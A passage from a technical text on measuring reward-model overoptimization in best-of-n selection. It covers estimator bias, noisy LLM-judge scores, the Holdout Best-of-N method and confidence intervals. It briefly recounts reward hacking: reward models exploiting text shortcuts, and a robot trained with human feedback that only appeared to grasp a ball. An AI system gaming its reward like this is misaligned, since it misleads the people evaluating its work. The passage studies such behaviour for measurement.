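The formula of Gao and colleagues makes it possible to calculate the effect on a whole curve. Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.35, invented values that put the true peak at n = 20, and that the proxy reward is 1.2d. With a pool of 64 answers per prompt, the expected results are:

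| n | KL by formula | Gold, true | Gold, with replacement | Proxy, true | Proxy, with replacement | Gap, true | Gap, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.676 | 0.670 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.712 | 0.709 | 1.63 | 1.58 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 0.714 | 0.713 | 1.72 | 1.66 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 24 | 2.22 | 0.713 | 0.714 | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
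| 32 | 2.50 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 1.90 | 1.81 | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.671 | 0.697 | 2.14 | 1.98 | 1.47 | 1.28 |

The expected value of the subset average equals the true value in every row. Sampling with replacement makes the proxy reward too low throughout, and makes the gold reward too low up to its true peak and too high from shortly after it. The gold peak appears at n = 24 because 24 draws contain about 20 different answers.

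The estimated gap between proxy and gold reward is also too small at every n in the table. This happens whenever the true gap keeps growing with n, because the estimate mixes in the smaller gaps of weaker selections.

The shift of the peak matters little in practice here, because using n = 24 instead of n = 20 would lose only about 0.001 of gold reward. The error in the size of the fall is much worse. The gold reward actually falls by 0.044 between its peak and n = 64, but the curve with replacement falls by only 0.017, so it understates the overoptimization by about three fifths.

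The error also affects extrapolation. A curve of the form d(α − βd) drawn through the with-replacement values at n = 8 and n = 64 has α = 0.96 and β = 0.32. At n = 60,000, it predicts a gold reward of −0.16, while the true curve gives −0.34.

A larger pool removes most of this error. With 640 answers per prompt, the peak returns to n = 20 and the estimated gold reward at n = 64 is only 0.003 too high. But experimenters often choose a pool size equal to their largest n, in which case the error is largest at the right-hand end of the curve, where overoptimization is strongest.

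Coste and colleagues used a pool of 12,500, so resampling with replacement at n = 12,500 would have measured roughly best-of-7,900. This would have overstated the gold reward from a single reward model wherever that reward was falling. Under the conservative rules, the gold reward could still be rising, and there resampling would have understated it. The measured benefit of the ensemble would then have been too small, and a late fall in the ensemble's curve would have been easier to miss.

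### Errors in the gold score

The subset average is unbiased for the average gold score of the winner, whatever that score measures. If the available gold score is the true gold reward g plus an error e, the expected estimate is

$$G_n + \mathbb{E}\left[e(W_n)\right].$$

If the gold score's average error on the selected answer is the same at every n, the whole gold curve moves up or down and its peak stays at the same n. The curve's shape changes only if that average error changes with n. This is likely when the gold score and the proxy share mistakes, because a larger n then favours answers that both overrate.

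In the example above, suppose that shared mistakes add 0.1d to the measured gold reward. The coefficient α then appears to be 1.1 instead of 1, and the measured peak moves from n = 20 to n = 31. As with sampling with replacement, the peak appears at too large an n and the decline after it looks too small. Here a larger pool does not help, because the error is in the scores.

Gao and colleagues mention two versions of this problem. First, reward models may have correlated errors, so results from using one reward model to evaluate another may not carry over to human preferences. Second, their experiment cannot show any difference between the labels and what people really want. Human raters sometimes choose an answer, or a robot's action, that only looks right. In their example, a robot hand trained with human feedback only appeared to grasp a ball.

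*The Devil Is in the Details*, from 2025, gives an example of how reward models can come to share an error. Reward models for questions about images averaged 91.4% accuracy on test data from the same source as their training data, but only 68.1% on data from other sources. Much of the difference came from shortcuts in the text of the answers. When the researchers removed the images at test time, accuracy on data from the same source fell by less than three points on average.

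The researchers then used these reward models for best-of-64 selection, and GPT-4o judged the winners. One reward model was 100% accurate on test data from its own source, but selecting with it lowered the score on the LLaVA-Bench benchmark from 73.3 without selection to 69.6. Another reward model lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of several visual skills, from 43.4 to 39.9.

A validation model trained on a separate part of the same data, as in WebGPT, would probably have learned the same shortcuts, and its scores might well have shown an improvement. GPT-4o did not learn from those data sets in the same way, so its errors are less likely to match, although it surely has its own. Training reward models to rely less on the text raised the two scores to 73.8 and 44.5.

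Checking answers against a known solution avoids most of these errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used correctness as the gold reward and selected among up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, accuracy reached 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Errors in the gold score are unlikely to explain drops this large. But this method doesn't work for questions without a single right answer, such as most of those put to WebGPT.

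### The right-hand end and the best point

When n is close to N, the subset average has few effective labels per prompt. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the last point therefore uses only about 1,000 gold scores, one for each prompt, even though there are 12.5 million answers.

In the worked example, the true gold reward falls by only 0.044 between n = 20 and n = 64. Suppose the gold rewards of individual answers vary independently around the average for their rank, with a standard deviation of 1. With a pool of 64 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, this variation alone gives the estimated fall a standard error of 0.024. The true fall is less than twice that, so an experiment could easily miss it even with an unbiased estimator. With a pool of 640, the standard error would be about 0.004.

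The estimated curve can be smooth even when it is imprecise, because the errors at neighbouring values of n are strongly correlated. If the answers with the highest proxy rewards in a few pools happen to have low gold rewards, the gold curve bends down gradually, as it would under real overoptimization.

Reporting the highest point of an estimated curve introduces a bias of its own, even when every point is unbiased. The peak of the estimate is partly a real peak and partly a place where the random error happened to be positive. Formally,

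$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_n \hat G_n\right] \ \ge\ \max_n G_n,$$

because the maximum over n is at least as large as the estimate at the true best n, and that estimate has the correct average.

Suppose selection has no effect on the gold reward, so the true curve is flat, and we have 100 prompts, a pool of 64 samples per prompt and a gold-reward standard deviation of 1. If we estimate the gold reward only at n = 1 and n = 64 and report the higher estimate, it will be 0.04 too high on average. The measured drop from the higher estimate to the estimate at n = 64 will also average 0.04, although the true drop is zero. Adding more values of n can only increase both errors.

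*From Curiosity to Caution* reports results this way, giving the highest accuracy over all n, the accuracy at n = 512, and the difference between them. For the ordinary reward model on GSM8K, the difference of nearly eight points is much too large for this bias to explain. The paper's own method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and lowers the score of any answer whose features the network predicts badly. With this method, accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, from 82.6% to 81.1%, and some of that drop could come from choosing the highest point. The bias therefore slightly inflates the method's highest accuracy and makes it look slightly worse at preventing overoptimization.

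To avoid the bias, one can choose n using half of the prompts and report the gold reward at that n on the other half. This gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the chosen n, because the errors in the second half had no influence on the choice. The estimate may be a little below the true peak if the first half led to the wrong n.

### Choosing n from the curve

The exact position of the peak is hard to estimate but usually matters little. In the worked example, every n from 13 to 33 gives a gold reward within 0.01 of the best. Each reply requires n answers, so n = 13 needs 35% fewer answers than n = 20 for almost the same quality. A sensible rule is to take the smallest n whose estimated gold reward is close to the maximum.

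If the gold score probably shares errors with the proxy, that is another reason to choose a smaller n. The true peak is then likely to be at a smaller n than the measured one, and if it isn't, the smaller choice loses little reward.

The computing budget sometimes limits the number of answers before the gold reward starts to fall. Nakano and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the same computing budget, which allows a smaller model to write more answers. They found that some selection was usually worthwhile, but not too much. In their main tests, they used larger budgets for both more answers and a better model, with 4 answers from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion and 64 from one with 175 billion.

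## When the selecting score is itself noisy

The estimators so far assume that each answer has a fixed proxy reward. This is nearly true for a trained reward model, which normally gives the same text the same score. A language model used as a judge usually samples its verdict, so it may rate an answer 6 on one call and 8 on the next.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score the same 58 answers 50 times each. Variation between identical calls made up 23% of the variance in one judge's scores and 42% in the other's. The answers were all good, with averages above 9 out of 10, and because they differed so little in quality, the share of noise looks larger than it would for a more varied set.

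Such noise changes which answer is selected. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, took eight transcriptions of each of 39 tables and had a judge score each transcription three times. The same transcriptions scored highest all three times for only 41% of the tables.

### Why the winner's own score is too high

Suppose two answers are equally good, and the judge gives each a 6 or an 8 with equal probability, so each has a mean score of 7. Best-of-2 keeps the answer with the higher score. That score is 8 unless both answers get a 6, so it averages 7.5. If the judge scored the winner again, the new score would average 7.

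The overstatement grows with n. If the answers are equally good and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, it is 0.56σ at n = 2, 1.03σ at n = 4 and 2.34σ at n = 64. A graph of the winners' scores against n would therefore rise even though selection doesn't improve the answers.

Averaging over subsets does not remove this bias. If four equally good answers get the scores 8, 8, 6 and 6, five of the six pairs contain an 8, so the subset average for n = 2 is 7.67. Over all the scores the judge might have given, the subset average has a mean of 7.5, because it is an unbiased estimate of the score the winner was selected on. A larger pool brings the estimate closer to 7.5, but 7.5 still overstates how highly the judge rates the winner on average.

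If the judge scores each answer K times and the answer with the highest average is selected, the overstatement shrinks by a factor of √K. With two answers and ten scores each, an overstatement of 0.18σ remains.

### Three targets

Let R(a) be the score that the judge happens to give answer a during selection, or the average if it gives several. Let μ(a) be the judge's mean score for a over endless repetition, and let W be the winner by R. There are now three different quantities to estimate:

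$$\mathbb{E}[R(W)], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mu(W)], \qquad \mathbb{E}[g(W)].$$

When the selecting score is noisy, there are three quantities to distinguish: the score observed at selection, the judge's mean score for the winner, and the winner's gold reward. Without noise, the first two are equal.

For example, suppose answer A has a judge mean of 7 and a gold reward, from a careful human rating, of 5, while B has a judge mean of 6 and a gold reward of 8. Each judge score independently falls one point above or below its mean with equal probability. B then wins only when A scores 6 and B scores 7, which happens a quarter of the time. On average, the winner has an observed score of 7.25, a judge mean of 6.75 and a gold reward of 5.75. A judge without noise would always choose A, giving a judge mean of 7 and a gold reward of 5. Noise raises the gold reward here because the judge favors the worse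 answer and noise makes that answer win less often.

The subset average of gold rewards needs no correction. Each answer, paired with the score it received, is still an independent draw, so the earlier proof of unbiasedness applies to best-of-n with this noisy judge, as long as errors in the gold scores are unrelated to the noise in selection. A correction is needed when estimating the judge's mean score for the winner. That mean matters when the judge is the only evaluator available or when measuring the gap between proxy and gold reward. In the example, the observed scores give a gap of 1.5, but the judge overrates the winner by only 1.0 on average.

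The number of scores used for selection is part of the procedure being evaluated, so an estimate for one number of scores is not automatically valid for another. More scores usually help, but Shah and Li give an exception. In their example, two answers have judge means of 0 and 0.5, and each score is off by exactly 1 in either direction. Selecting by one score gives an expected judge mean of 0.375, while selecting by the average of two gives 0.344.

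### Holdout Best-of-N with three scores per answer

Shah and Li estimate the judge's mean score for the winner by using separate scores to select and evaluate it. Their method, Holdout Best-of-N, selects with all but one of each answer's scores, evaluates with the remaining one, and repeats this with a different score held out each time.

Take a pool of three answers with three scores each, and let n = 2:

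| Answer | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 5 |

In the first round, the averages of scores 1 and 2 decide the winners. They are 8.5 for A and 6.5 for both B and C. A wins its two pairs, and B and C share the third, so their weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Applying these weights to score 3 gives 7.00. The other two rounds work the same way:

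| Scores used to select | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Score used to evaluate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3 | 7.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 7.67 |
| 3 and 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | 7.00 |

The Holdout estimate is the mean of the three rounds, 7.22. Selecting with all three scores and then reporting the winners' averages would give 7.78.

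In each round, the evaluating score does not affect which answer wins. If the judge's scores are independent, the expected value of the evaluating score is therefore the winner's judge mean, and the weights average over subsets and ties as before. This makes each round's estimate unbiased, and so is the mean of the three estimates. However, this mean estimates the result of selecting with two scores, because no round selects with all three.

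The rotation reduces random error without more calls to the judge. It also limits the effect of one kind of drift. If the judge raises every score in one column of the table by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the estimate moves only by the average shift across columns. It therefore helps to collect each column in one session, so that a change in the judge's leniency between sessions affects all the answers equally.

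### Why selection must use fewer scores than the table holds

Shah and Li study a procedure that selects a winner using J new scores per answer. Their main theorem is that an unbiased estimate of the winner's judge mean can be computed from a table of K scores per answer if and only if J is smaller than K. This holds for every pool size N and every n from 2 to N, assuming only that the scores are independent and that all scores of the same answer have the same distribution.

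Column splitting proves one half of the theorem, since J columns can select and at least one remains to evaluate. For the other half, consider two answers and a judge that returns only 1 or 0. The first answer gets a 1 with probability $\mu_1$, and the second always gets a 0. The first answer then wins unless all J of its scores are 0, in which case a coin decides. The expected judge mean of the winner is

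$$\mu_1\left(1-\tfrac12(1-\mu_1)^J\right),$$

a polynomial in $\mu_1$ of degree J + 1. The average of any rule based on K such scores per answer is a polynomial of degree at most K, for the same reason as in the proof that a pool of N answers cannot give an unbiased estimate for n > N. The two can agree everywhere only if J + 1 is at most K. For larger pools, Shah and Li add answers that always get the same lower score, which leaves the degree unchanged.

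The limit can remain even if we assume a particular kind of noise. Shah and Li prove that, for two answers and normal noise of known variance, J must still be smaller than K.

An experimenter who can still call the judge can get an unbiased estimate of the judge's mean for the winner by scoring the winner once more. Best-of-4 with three scores per answer would then take 13 calls instead of 12. This does not contradict the theorem, because the new score was not in the table. Averaging over every subset of a larger pool would require a new score for each of the N − n + 1 answers that can win. Picking one of these answers at random, with probability equal to its weight, and scoring only that one takes only one new call but gives a noisier estimate.

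If the deployed system scores each answer only once, J is 1 and two scores per answer are enough.

### The cost of removing the bias

For normal noise with variance σ², Shah and Li measure an estimator by its largest mean squared error over all possible judge means. For fixed N and n, the best unbiased estimators have an error of order σ²/√K, and Holdout with J = K − 1 achieves this rate without knowing σ. Allowing bias reduces the best possible error to order σ²/K.

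The difference comes from answers that are nearly tied. When score 2 is used for evaluation, score 1 helps choose the winner, and vice versa. If both scores favour the same answer, that answer is more likely to win both rounds and both evaluations tend to be high, whereas if the scores disagree, both evaluations tend to be low. The errors of different rounds are therefore positively correlated, so averaging the rounds reduces them only slowly.

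For two equally good answers, Shah and Li's formula gives Holdout a mean squared error of 0.032σ² at K = 100, compared with 0.010σ² for reporting the higher of the two averages. At K = 1,000, the errors are 0.0081σ² and 0.0010σ².

Most of this added error disappears if selection uses a smaller share of the scores. When J is half of K, the best unbiased estimator for two equally good answers with known σ has an error of about 0.85σ²/K, slightly less than the biased estimate's σ²/K. Shah and Li prove that, for fixed J and bounded scores, the error of the rotating estimate falls at least as fast as 1/K, whatever the size of the pool.

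Another simulation covered the common case of J = 1, with eight answers, n = 8 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The judge means were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. With four scores per answer, the typical error was 0.24 for the rotating estimate and 0.85 for reusing the winning score. With eight scores per answer, the rotating estimate's error fell to 0.14, but the error from reuse fell only to 0.83 because nearly all of it was bias.

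### Simulations with 16 scores

With 16 scores per answer and selection by 15, reusing the scores is much less harmful, and Shah and Li found that it usually had the lower error for a single pool. The reuse estimate in this comparison is the subset average of each winner's mean over all 16 scores. The noise had variance 1. In the "two tied" cases the judge means were 0, 0, −1, −2 and so on, and in the "separated" cases they were 0, −1, −2 and so on. The mean squared errors were:

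| Pool size N | n | Judge means | Holdout | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | All equal | 0.0366 | 0.0391 |
| 4 | 2 | Two tied for best | 0.0262 | 0.0244 |
| 4 | 2 | Separated | 0.0247 | 0.0243 |
| 8 | 4 | All equal | 0.0452 | 0.0798 |
| 8 | 4 | Two tied for best | 0.0250 | 0.0223 |
| 8 | 4 | Separated | 0.0226 | 0.0222 |
| 8 | 8 | All equal | 0.1821 | 0.1496 |
| 8 | 8 | Two tied for best | 0.1181 | 0.0626 |
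| 8 | 8 | Separated | 0.0669 | 0.0623 |

Reuse did better than holdout in seven of the nine cases, though only slightly when the answers were well separated. In the two cases where holdout did better, the answers were equally good and n was smaller than N.

These figures are for one pool, and averaging over prompts again favours the unbiased method. With eight equally good answers and n = 8, the reuse estimate is 0.36 too high on average, and the square of this bias accounts for about 0.127 of its error of 0.150. Holdout's error is all variance, so averaging over two such prompts is enough to make it more accurate than reuse. When two answers are tied for best, Holdout needs four prompts. When one of the eight answers is clearly the best, the reuse estimate has a bias of only about 0.003 and remains more accurate for up to several hundred prompts.

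### When repeated scores are correlated

Holdout depends on the evaluating score being independent of the scores that chose the winner. If an answer's scores share an error, a lucky answer is lucky in the evaluation too. Shah and Li simulated this for pools of 16 answers with n = 4, eight scores per answer and noise with a standard deviation of 0.4:

| Correlation between scores of one answer | Bias against selection with independent scores | Bias against the selection actually made |
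|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The mean judge scores in these pools had a standard deviation of 0.22, so at a correlation of 0.8 the bias is larger than a typical difference in quality. The last column is worse because averaging the selecting scores does not cancel shared errors. The winners are weaker than they would be with independent scores, and the evaluation still overrates them.

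The experiments all use synthetic scores, so they don't show whether real judges meet Shah and Li's assumptions. There is evidence from real judges, but it is easy to misread.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten verdicts per item from seven open-weight models that checked answers against a reference. On the balanced half of their benchmark, verdicts on the same item had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts carried as much information as one or two independent ones. This correlation describes errors relative to the correct label, so it does not by itself undermine Holdout. A judge that accepts a particular wrong answer nine times out of ten has a high mean score for that answer, but its repeated verdicts can still vary independently around that mean, as Zhang and Martinez assume in their own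 model. Their result shows that the judge's mean can be far from the gold reward, a gap that Holdout is not designed to measure.

If the model and prompt stay fixed and each call uses its own random numbers, the scores should be nearly guaranteed to vary independently around their mean. Conditions that several calls share, such as the hardware or the model version, can break this independence. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays repeatedly and found that random sampling of the text accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats. Where that share is low, much of the variation comes from other sources, which calls made together might share. Changing the model version moved the average grade by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, so a table of scores should never mix versions.

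Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely next word, does not remove all the variation. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four such judges ten times on the same comparisons. Between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how cloud services group and route requests, but did not test this. If that is the cause, calls sent together could share errors.

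Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) measured the effect of time directly, though for a model solving a problem instead of judging. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, they gave the same version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly cycles explained about 20% of the variance in the averages of ten, which is only about 2% of the variance of single attempts, because single attempts vary much more than averages. A correlation of 0.02 between a judge's scores would bias Holdout by about 0.01 in the simulated setting above. The bias would be smaller if the cycles moved the scores of all answers together.

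Holdout requires repeated scores of competing answers to be independent, and none of these experiments tests that. The evidence suggests that the correlation is small for a fixed model with random sampling, but it is too indirect to rule out a correlation of 0.1.

Using a single score without random sampling brings other problems. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes a 2026 pilot in which the judge's scores did not change at all between runs, so its measured reliability was perfect regardless of its quality. Holdout has no noise to correct in such scores, but they may still be poor. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three models check summaries for factual errors. For each model, the majority of three random verdicts agreed with human labels 1.4 to 3 percentage points more often than a single verdict without random sampling.

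Using several different judges is not a simple substitute either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) combined judges from seven model families and found that they shared many errors, so the panel did not clearly beat its best member. Different judges also have different mean scores, but Holdout assumes that all scores of an answer come from the same distribution.

Shah and Li suggest looking for shared errors by randomising the order of the calls and repeating them in separate sessions. One can also rescore the winners on another day and compare the new scores with the held-out ones. If the held-out scores are higher on average, the original calls probably shared errors, or the judge has become stricter. Rescoring a few random answers at the same time helps distinguish these explanations, because a stricter judge would lower their scores too.

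## Error bars and the division of a sampling budget

An experiment usually reports the mean of the estimates from T prompts. This mean has two sources of error. The prompts are only a sample of those one could have asked, and some get better answers than others. On each prompt, the subset average also misses the true value $G_n(x)$, because the pool is finite and gold labels can be noisy. If the prompts are independent draws and each has its own pool, the variance of the mean is

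$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat G_n(x_t)\right) = \frac1T\left(\operatorname{Var}_x\left[G_n(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{Var}(\hat G_n(x)\mid x)\right]\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is the between-prompt variance, and the second is the average estimation error within a prompt. Larger pools reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce the effect of both. With a between-prompt variance of 0.25 and 100 prompts, the standard error is at least 0.05, however large the pools are.

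*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of ordinary benchmark scores in the same way, treating the questions as draws from a larger, unseen population. Someone who cares only about the exact prompts in the set can drop the between-prompt term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a driving test with public questions as an example of this case. Most experiments on overoptimization are meant to apply to other prompts too, so they need both terms.

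### One estimate per prompt

The standard error does not require knowing the two terms separately. Compute one estimate $H_t$ for each prompt, and let $\bar H$ be their mean. Then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_H}{\sqrt T}, \qquad s_H^2 = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(H_t-\bar H)^2.$$

Shah and Li give this formula for their Holdout estimator, and it works equally well for the subset average. The spread of the per-prompt estimates includes both kinds of variation. For large T, the interval $\bar H \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$ contains the true mean about 95% of the time. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, Shah and Li also give an interval with at least 95% coverage for any number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, this second interval is ±0.043, while the $\pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$ interval is at most ±0.031.

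Counting subsets instead of prompts makes the error bar far too small. Suppose n = 32, the pool has 64 answers, and gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the proxy. All the subsets share the same 64 answers, so the estimate has only about three effective labels and a standard error of about 0.58. Treating the 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets as independent would give a standard error of less than a billionth. Dividing the standard deviation across B randomly drawn subsets by √B is the same mistake, because the result measures only the noise from drawing the subsets.

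Miller warns against the equivalent error in ordinary benchmarks, pooling all answers to all questions and treating them as independent. Prompts can also be related to each other, as in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when allowing for this grouping and 0.44 when ignoring it.

The independent unit in such data is the whole group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups for this reason, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps all paraphrases of a question together. If an experiment has several pools for one prompt, Shah and Li recommend averaging them and counting the prompt once.

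### Resampling whole prompts

The bootstrap can also estimate these error bars by simulation. It draws T prompts from the set with replacement, keeps each prompt's estimate unchanged, and takes the mean. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these means forms a 95% confidence interval. For a plain mean over many prompts, this interval nearly matches the one from the formula, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in that case. It is more useful for quantities whose standard error has no simple formula, such as a ratio of two means.

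Prompts can be resampled with replacement without biasing the mean, because the final step is an average over prompts. Some prompts are counted twice and others are left out, but these effects cancel over all resamples, so the resampled means are centred on the original mean. Drawing an answer twice within a pool weakens the selection because it leaves fewer distinct answers to select from, so one should resample the prompts and leave each pool intact.

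Resampling answers also gives unreliable error bars. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) studied the best score among k training runs, as Dodge and colleagues had done. They simulated pools of 50 scores from known distributions and computed 95% bootstrap intervals within each pool. For both the subset average and the with-replacement average, the intervals contained the true value nearly 95% of the time when k was small, but much less often when k was large. A resampled pool can never contain a score above the highest one observed, so it understates how much higher the true maximum might be.

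Lourie and colleagues offer exact confidence bands for the median best score instead. At 80% confidence, a band that covers every k up to 64 takes about 400 runs. They need this method because they have only one pool per model. An experiment with 1,000 prompts has 1,000 separate pools, so the spread between prompts measures the error directly, even at n = N.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) bootstrapped over prompts. They sampled 256 answers for each of 1,000 prompts and computed the best-of-n rewards with the exact rank weights. They also measured the share of the gain in proxy reward that the gold reward does not match. At n = 64, this share averaged 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. The share depends on the ratio of the gold gain to the proxy gain, so each bootstrap resample should average both gains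 over prompts before taking their ratio.

The bootstrap does not remove the bias that comes from reporting the highest point of a curve. The maximum of the original curve is already too high on average, and the maximum of a resampled curve is, on average, at least as high. In simulated training curves with no real decline, Wang, Du and colleagues found an average fall of 0.09 standard deviations when they measured from the raw maximum, and 0.02 when they smoothed the curve first.

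### Errors shared along the curve

The points on a gold curve usually share prompts as well as pools. If those prompts happen to be easy, every point is too high, even if the curve looks smooth.

Lourie and colleagues show how misleading such curves can be. They drew two different samples of 25 training runs for each classifier from Tang and colleagues' comparison of a perceptron and an LSTM. In the first sample, the LSTM moved ahead after 13 runs under the subset average and after 20 under the with-replacement average. In the second, it never moved ahead under either estimator. The choice of sample mattered much more than the choice of estimator, and the problem was not visible in either curve.

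One can test whether the gold reward falls between two values of n by computing the difference between the two estimates for each prompt and applying the standard-error formula to the differences. This cancels any effect of a prompt's difficulty that is the same at both values. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts and pools of 64, the measured fall from n = 20 to n = 64 has a standard error of 0.024 if the true fall is the same on every prompt. Treating the two estimates as independent would give 0.041 if the between-prompt variance is 0.25 at both values.

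The same method works for two reward models that select from the same pools. Suppose they give these gold estimates on four prompts:

| Prompt | Reward model A | Reward model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

If the two columns came from different prompts, the difference would have a standard error of 0.25. Pairing by prompt reduces it to 0.04, because most of the variation is between prompts and affects both reward models. Four prompts are too few for the ±1.96 rule, so a real comparison needs many more.

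*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares three or more reward models using repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests for any difference among them. With two models, this analysis is equivalent to the paired test. Comparing every pair separately raises the chance of a false finding, and evalci adjusts its results for the number of comparisons.

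On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang finds that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang finds that the randomness of the answers usually adds more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. The data cover only right-or-wrong scores without best-of-n selection, so the balance may differ for gold rewards under strong selection.

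Separate 95% intervals at each n have less than a 95% chance of all containing their true values. With seven independent points, at least one interval would miss 30% of the time. The points on a gold curve are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%. The bootstrap over prompts can give a 95% band for the whole curve. Each resampled curve has a largest deviation from the original curve at any n, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest deviations replaces 1.96 as the multiplier on the standard error at every n.

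### Dividing a fixed number of answers

Suppose an experimenter can afford 25,600 answers and wants to estimate the gold reward at n = 64. Each gold label varies independently with variance 1 around the average for its rank, and the between-prompt variance is 0.25. If there is no other error, the variance within a prompt is 1 divided by the effective number of labels:

| Pool size | Prompts | Effective labels | Variance within a prompt | Variance of the mean |
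|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 400 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.0031 |
| 128 | 200 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.0029 |
| 256 | 100 | 7.0 | 0.14 | 0.0039 |

An intermediate pool size is best. Doubling the pool from 64 to 128 halves the number of prompts but triples the effective number of labels. Doubling it again only slightly more than doubles the effective number of labels, and by then most of the remaining variance is between prompts.

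For large n, the approximation of 2N/n − 1 effective labels gives a simple rule for the best pool size. If τ is the standard deviation of the labels and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between prompts, the variance is lowest at

$$N \approx \frac n2\left(1+\frac{\tau}{\sigma_b}\right)$$

when τ is larger than $\sigma_b$, and at N = n otherwise. Here the best size is 96, with a variance of 0.0028. This is so close to the values for 64 and 128 that any pool size between them is reasonable.

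At small n, spreading the answers over more prompts is always better. For n = 1, the standard error in this example is 0.026 with 400 prompts and 64 answers each, and 0.050 with 100 prompts and 256 answers each. In Miller's example, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of an ordinary benchmark score, but the number of questions is fixed. If the total number of answers is fixed and new questions are available, one answer per question is best. Estimating best-of-n reward needs larger pools only because it requires at least n answers per prompt and because precision rises quickly as the pool grows just beyond n.

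Paired comparisons need larger pools because much of the between-prompt variation cancels. Suppose we want to measure how much best-of-64 improves on a single answer, and this improvement has a between-prompt variance of only 0.04. The best pool size is then 192, which gives the estimate a variance of 0.0018, compared with 0.0026 for pools of 64.

A small pilot experiment can provide the variances. If 2n answers are sampled for each prompt and split at random into two halves, each half gives an independent best-of-n estimate. The covariance between the two estimates across prompts estimates the between-prompt variance, and the rest of each estimate's variance is within-prompt error. Shah and Li recommend multiplying the budget used on one prompt by the variance of its estimate and choosing the unbiased design with the smallest product.

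### Which answers need gold labels

Scoring and ranking the whole pool with the proxy usually takes little compute, but gold labels from people are expensive. The rank weights show how to use fewer of these labels.

In a pool of 128 at n = 64, the lowest 63 answers have zero weight. The top seven have weights of about 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.007, which add up to 99.3% of the total. In general, the k highest-ranked answers carry the weight

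$$1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom Nn} \approx 1-\left(1-\frac nN\right)^k,$$

which is the probability that a random subset contains at least one of them. With 200 prompts, labelling only the top seven answers takes 1,400 labels instead of 25,600.

This leaves out 0.7% of the weight. If the experimenter rescales the seven weights to sum to 1, the error is 0.7% of the difference between the average gold rewards of the labelled and unlabelled winners. A difference of one point would shift the estimate by 0.007. The experimenter can remove this bias entirely with one more label per prompt, by choosing one of the remaining answers at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and giving its gold reward the whole missing 0.7%. The extra label adds almost no noise.

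The greater drawback is that these labels are not enough to estimate the rest of the curve. The same seven answers carry only 37% of the weight at n = 8 and 5% at n = 1, so we cannot tell from their labels how much selection improved on a single answer. Labelling a few answers chosen at random from the whole pool would provide the n = 1 baseline. The labels are also specific to one proxy, because another reward model may rank different answers at the top, and those would need to be labelled too.

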